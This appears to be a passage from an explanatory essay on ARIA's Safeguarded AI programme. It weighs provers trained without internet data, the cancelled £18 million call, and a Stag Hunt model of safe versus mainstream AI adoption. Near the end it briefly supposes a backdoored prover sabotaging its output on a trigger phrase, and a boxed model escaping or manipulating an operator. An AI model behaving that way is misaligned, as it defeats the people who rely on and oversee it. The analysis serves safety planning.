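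A narrow system can still be valuable. Hubinger thought that the economic benefits of a purely scientific AI might exceed those of any other kind. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate guaranteed-safe AI in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. But frontier models can compete in valuable fields too, so a field's value isn't a reason to prefer a prover trained without internet data.

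### What ARIA cancelled

General AI progress can quickly overtake a specialised project, and ARIA asked applicants to plan for this when it offered £18 million for machine learning in June 2025. They had to propose measures of success, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict the results over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources and explain how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own.

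ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The deadline was 1 October 2025, but ARIA stopped the selection without choosing a winner.

Dalrymple explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 28 November 2025). The last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, both in his own judgement and on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. He had come to think that ARIA would more likely than not fund none of the applicants. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because he now expected many of the capabilities it would develop to "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop the selection, and the chief executive agreed.

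The cancelled work would have adapted frontier models. In version 2.0 of the programme thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann describes the £18 million as money originally set aside for "ML fine-tuning". ARIA's decision is only indirect evidence about training a prover from scratch, because ARIA did not consider and reject that option.

If adapting a frontier model soon looked unnecessary, a team that gave up pretraining altogether would find it even harder to keep up. But ARIA stopped because it expected others to develop the same capabilities anyway, and there is much less reason to expect anyone else to develop an ignorant prover. ARIA looks for capabilities that are unlikely to exist without its help. An ignorant prover would meet that condition better than a fine-tuned frontier model, though it would still have to be worth having.

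Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. She wants many AI agents to be able to use them in parallel. One idea is to run the proof checker on the same machines as the language model that generates the proofs, so that the model gets the result quickly. Another is to store programs and proofs in a form that language models can work with directly, rather than in ordinary text files.

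These tools could make frontier models even better at proving theorems. In the November interview, Dalrymple said ARIA would release the tools openly so that AI companies could train their models with them. For example, a model might have to write a firewall and prove that the firewall is secure. This is harder to cheat on than ordinary programming tests, because the proof must cover every case. But an open checker and a large collection of formal statements would also help anyone who wanted to train a prover from scratch.

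ARIA later changed the applications too, dropping a planned call for work on physical systems such as power grids and turning mainly to cybersecurity. It explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, disproving the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If people could get similarly dangerous AI elsewhere, ARIA's planned secure facility would protect the world less, and so would training one prover without internet data.

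Cybersecurity also had a promising precedent in an American defence programme, which had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle was the human work each proof required, which Ammann hopes AI will reduce.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI as "a central means" of attempting proofs that would otherwise be impractical. A separate group attacks the software the teams build. ARIA's summary of the call sets no condition on how the AI was trained, and the teams work in eight-week cycles, which favour models that already exist.

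Ammann expects AI agents to be useful without anyone having to trust them blindly, but notes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Without that assumption, the case for a prover trained without internet data is stronger.

### Why rivals might not wait

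A careful developer could lose a race to a less careful one. In version 1.1 of the thesis, Dalrymple therefore hoped for an agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until freer use was safe. He thought such an agreement could hold if it was needed for less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time.

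These thresholds come from a simple game in an appendix. Each of two players, such as companies or countries, chooses either safe design or mainstream AI. Safe design earns only a share α₀ of the mainstream income for the first T years and the full amount afterwards. Later income counts for less, at a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate when Dalrymple wrote. Over the whole future, safe design is then worth this fraction of mainstream AI:

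α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

For example, if T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%, then γ^T is about 0.595 and α is about 0.66.

Dalrymple assumes a 0.6% chance of a catastrophic accident with safe design and a 50% chance with mainstream AI. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. Losing to mainstream AI leaves a player with 10% of the winner's value, while losing to a safe design leaves at least 99%, because he assumes that the winner would share the benefits. An accident is worth 0 to everyone, and winning with mainstream AI that works is worth 1. The expected payoffs for α = 0.66 are:

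| Your choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

You do better by making the same choice as your rival. Safe design gives you 0.66 rather than 0.51 if your rival chooses it, and mainstream AI gives you 0.28 rather than 0.08 if your rival chooses that. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Both players could settle on safe design, or both could stay with mainstream AI and be worse off.

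The choice therefore depends on trust. Let q be the probability that your rival chooses safe design. You gain 0.15 by matching a safe rival and lose 0.20 by being the only safe player, so safe design is the better choice only if

0.15q > 0.20(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 57%.

The type of game depends on α. Above about 0.505 it is a Stag Hunt. Between 0.278 and 0.505 it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would be better off if both chose safe design, but each does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does. Below 0.278 it is a Deadlock, where both players are worse off if both choose safe design than if both choose mainstream AI. The table applies these boundaries to three situations that Dalrymple describes and to the exact values of his thresholds.

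| Situation | Years (T) | Share of income meanwhile (α₀) | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw safe design when he wrote | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Exactly at the thresholds | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| How people would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag Hunt |
| The reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag Hunt |

The thresholds are slightly too generous when combined. With 5% of the income, the safe period could last only about 14 years, and a 15-year period would need about 8.6%. The length of the period matters much more than the income. If it is shorter than about 13 years, the game is a Stag Hunt even if safe design earns nothing until the period ends.

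This counts against a prover that takes longer to develop. Suppose that two players have agreed on safe design with a period of 10 years, and that an ignorant prover would remove the entire 0.6% risk of an accident. A delay of more than about eight weeks would outweigh that benefit. With a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also considers, the limit would be about nine months. Both figures depend on his assumed 0.6%, which nobody has measured, but they show why developers who already trust proof checking would be reluctant to wait.

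The hope of agreement also depends on a guess that the chance of an accident with mainstream AI is 50%, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence either way. If the players thought the chance was below about 34%, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma even with a period of only 10 years.

By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international consensus on this approach less likely, and shifted the programme towards making society more resilient. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that the United States and China had since begun a dialogue on AI. The talks might build some of the trust that a Stag Hunt requires, but they are far from an agreement to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems.

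### Who might pay for an ignorant prover

The calculation looks different when a failure would be extremely expensive. If an expert-day costs £1,000, the 360 extra days in the invented project cost £360,000. Ignoring the cost of building the prover, this is worth paying if

(reduction in the probability of disaster) × (cost of the disaster) > £360,000

If a disaster would cost £10 million, training the prover without internet data would have to reduce the disaster's probability by 3.6 percentage points to justify its cost. If the disaster would cost £1 billion, a reduction of 0.036 points, or about one in 2,800, would be enough. The operator of a national power grid might reasonably pay for that reduction.

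But £360,000 could instead pay for 360 days of expert work on the specification, where a mistake can make a perfect proof useless. The operator should choose an ignorant prover only if it is a better use of the money than this work, more auditing or another proof checker.

An ignorant prover may be good value for society but not for its buyer. Suppose it reduces the probability of the £1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth £1 million on average. If the buyer would bear only a tenth of the damage, that reduction is worth £100,000 to the buyer, who will choose the cheaper pretrained prover. A law that made the buyer pay for all the damage would change that decision. A regulator could also require ignorant provers for some systems.

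Recent American policy has focused on frontier models and the companies that make them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. Evaluating a finished model is different from limiting what a prover may learn. Before imposing such limits, a regulator would have to conclude that checking the proofs wasn't enough. That conclusion is easier to defend when the AI also designs the controller, because it can then choose among many valid designs.

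Government control of frontier models could give programmes another good reason to own a prover, since a programme that relies on another organisation's model could lose access in the middle of a project. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes how OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not want it to become the normal procedure. But a pretrained model with openly available weights would also prevent this loss of access, and would probably prove more theorems than a prover trained without internet data.

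Classified work has similar needs. An intelligence agency can't send a theorem about a secret system to a company's servers, so the prover must run on the agency's own computers. The agency might also worry about the prover's training data, because an enemy could plant documents on the internet that teach a model to behave differently when it sees a certain phrase. The checker would still reject false proofs, but a sabotaged prover could withhold valid ones or choose the worst acceptable design.

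A prover trained from scratch would largely remove this danger, because the agency could generate all the training data itself. The agency would be paying mainly for this control over the data, and the prover's lack of information about people would be a useful side effect.

A failure of a boxed frontier model might also create demand for provers trained without internet data, depending on what went wrong. If the model escaped through a flaw in the software around it, buyers would probably ask for a stronger box, since ignorance of people would have made little difference. If the model instead persuaded an operator to help it, or chose a controller because it would hurt people, buyers would have a much better reason to want a prover that knew nothing about people.

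Such a failure could also make developers willing to wait longer. If it convinced them that the risk of an accident with safe design was 6%, rather than Dalrymple's 0.6%, and that an ignorant prover would eliminate that risk, the longest delay worth accepting in his model would rise from about eight weeks to about 19 months.
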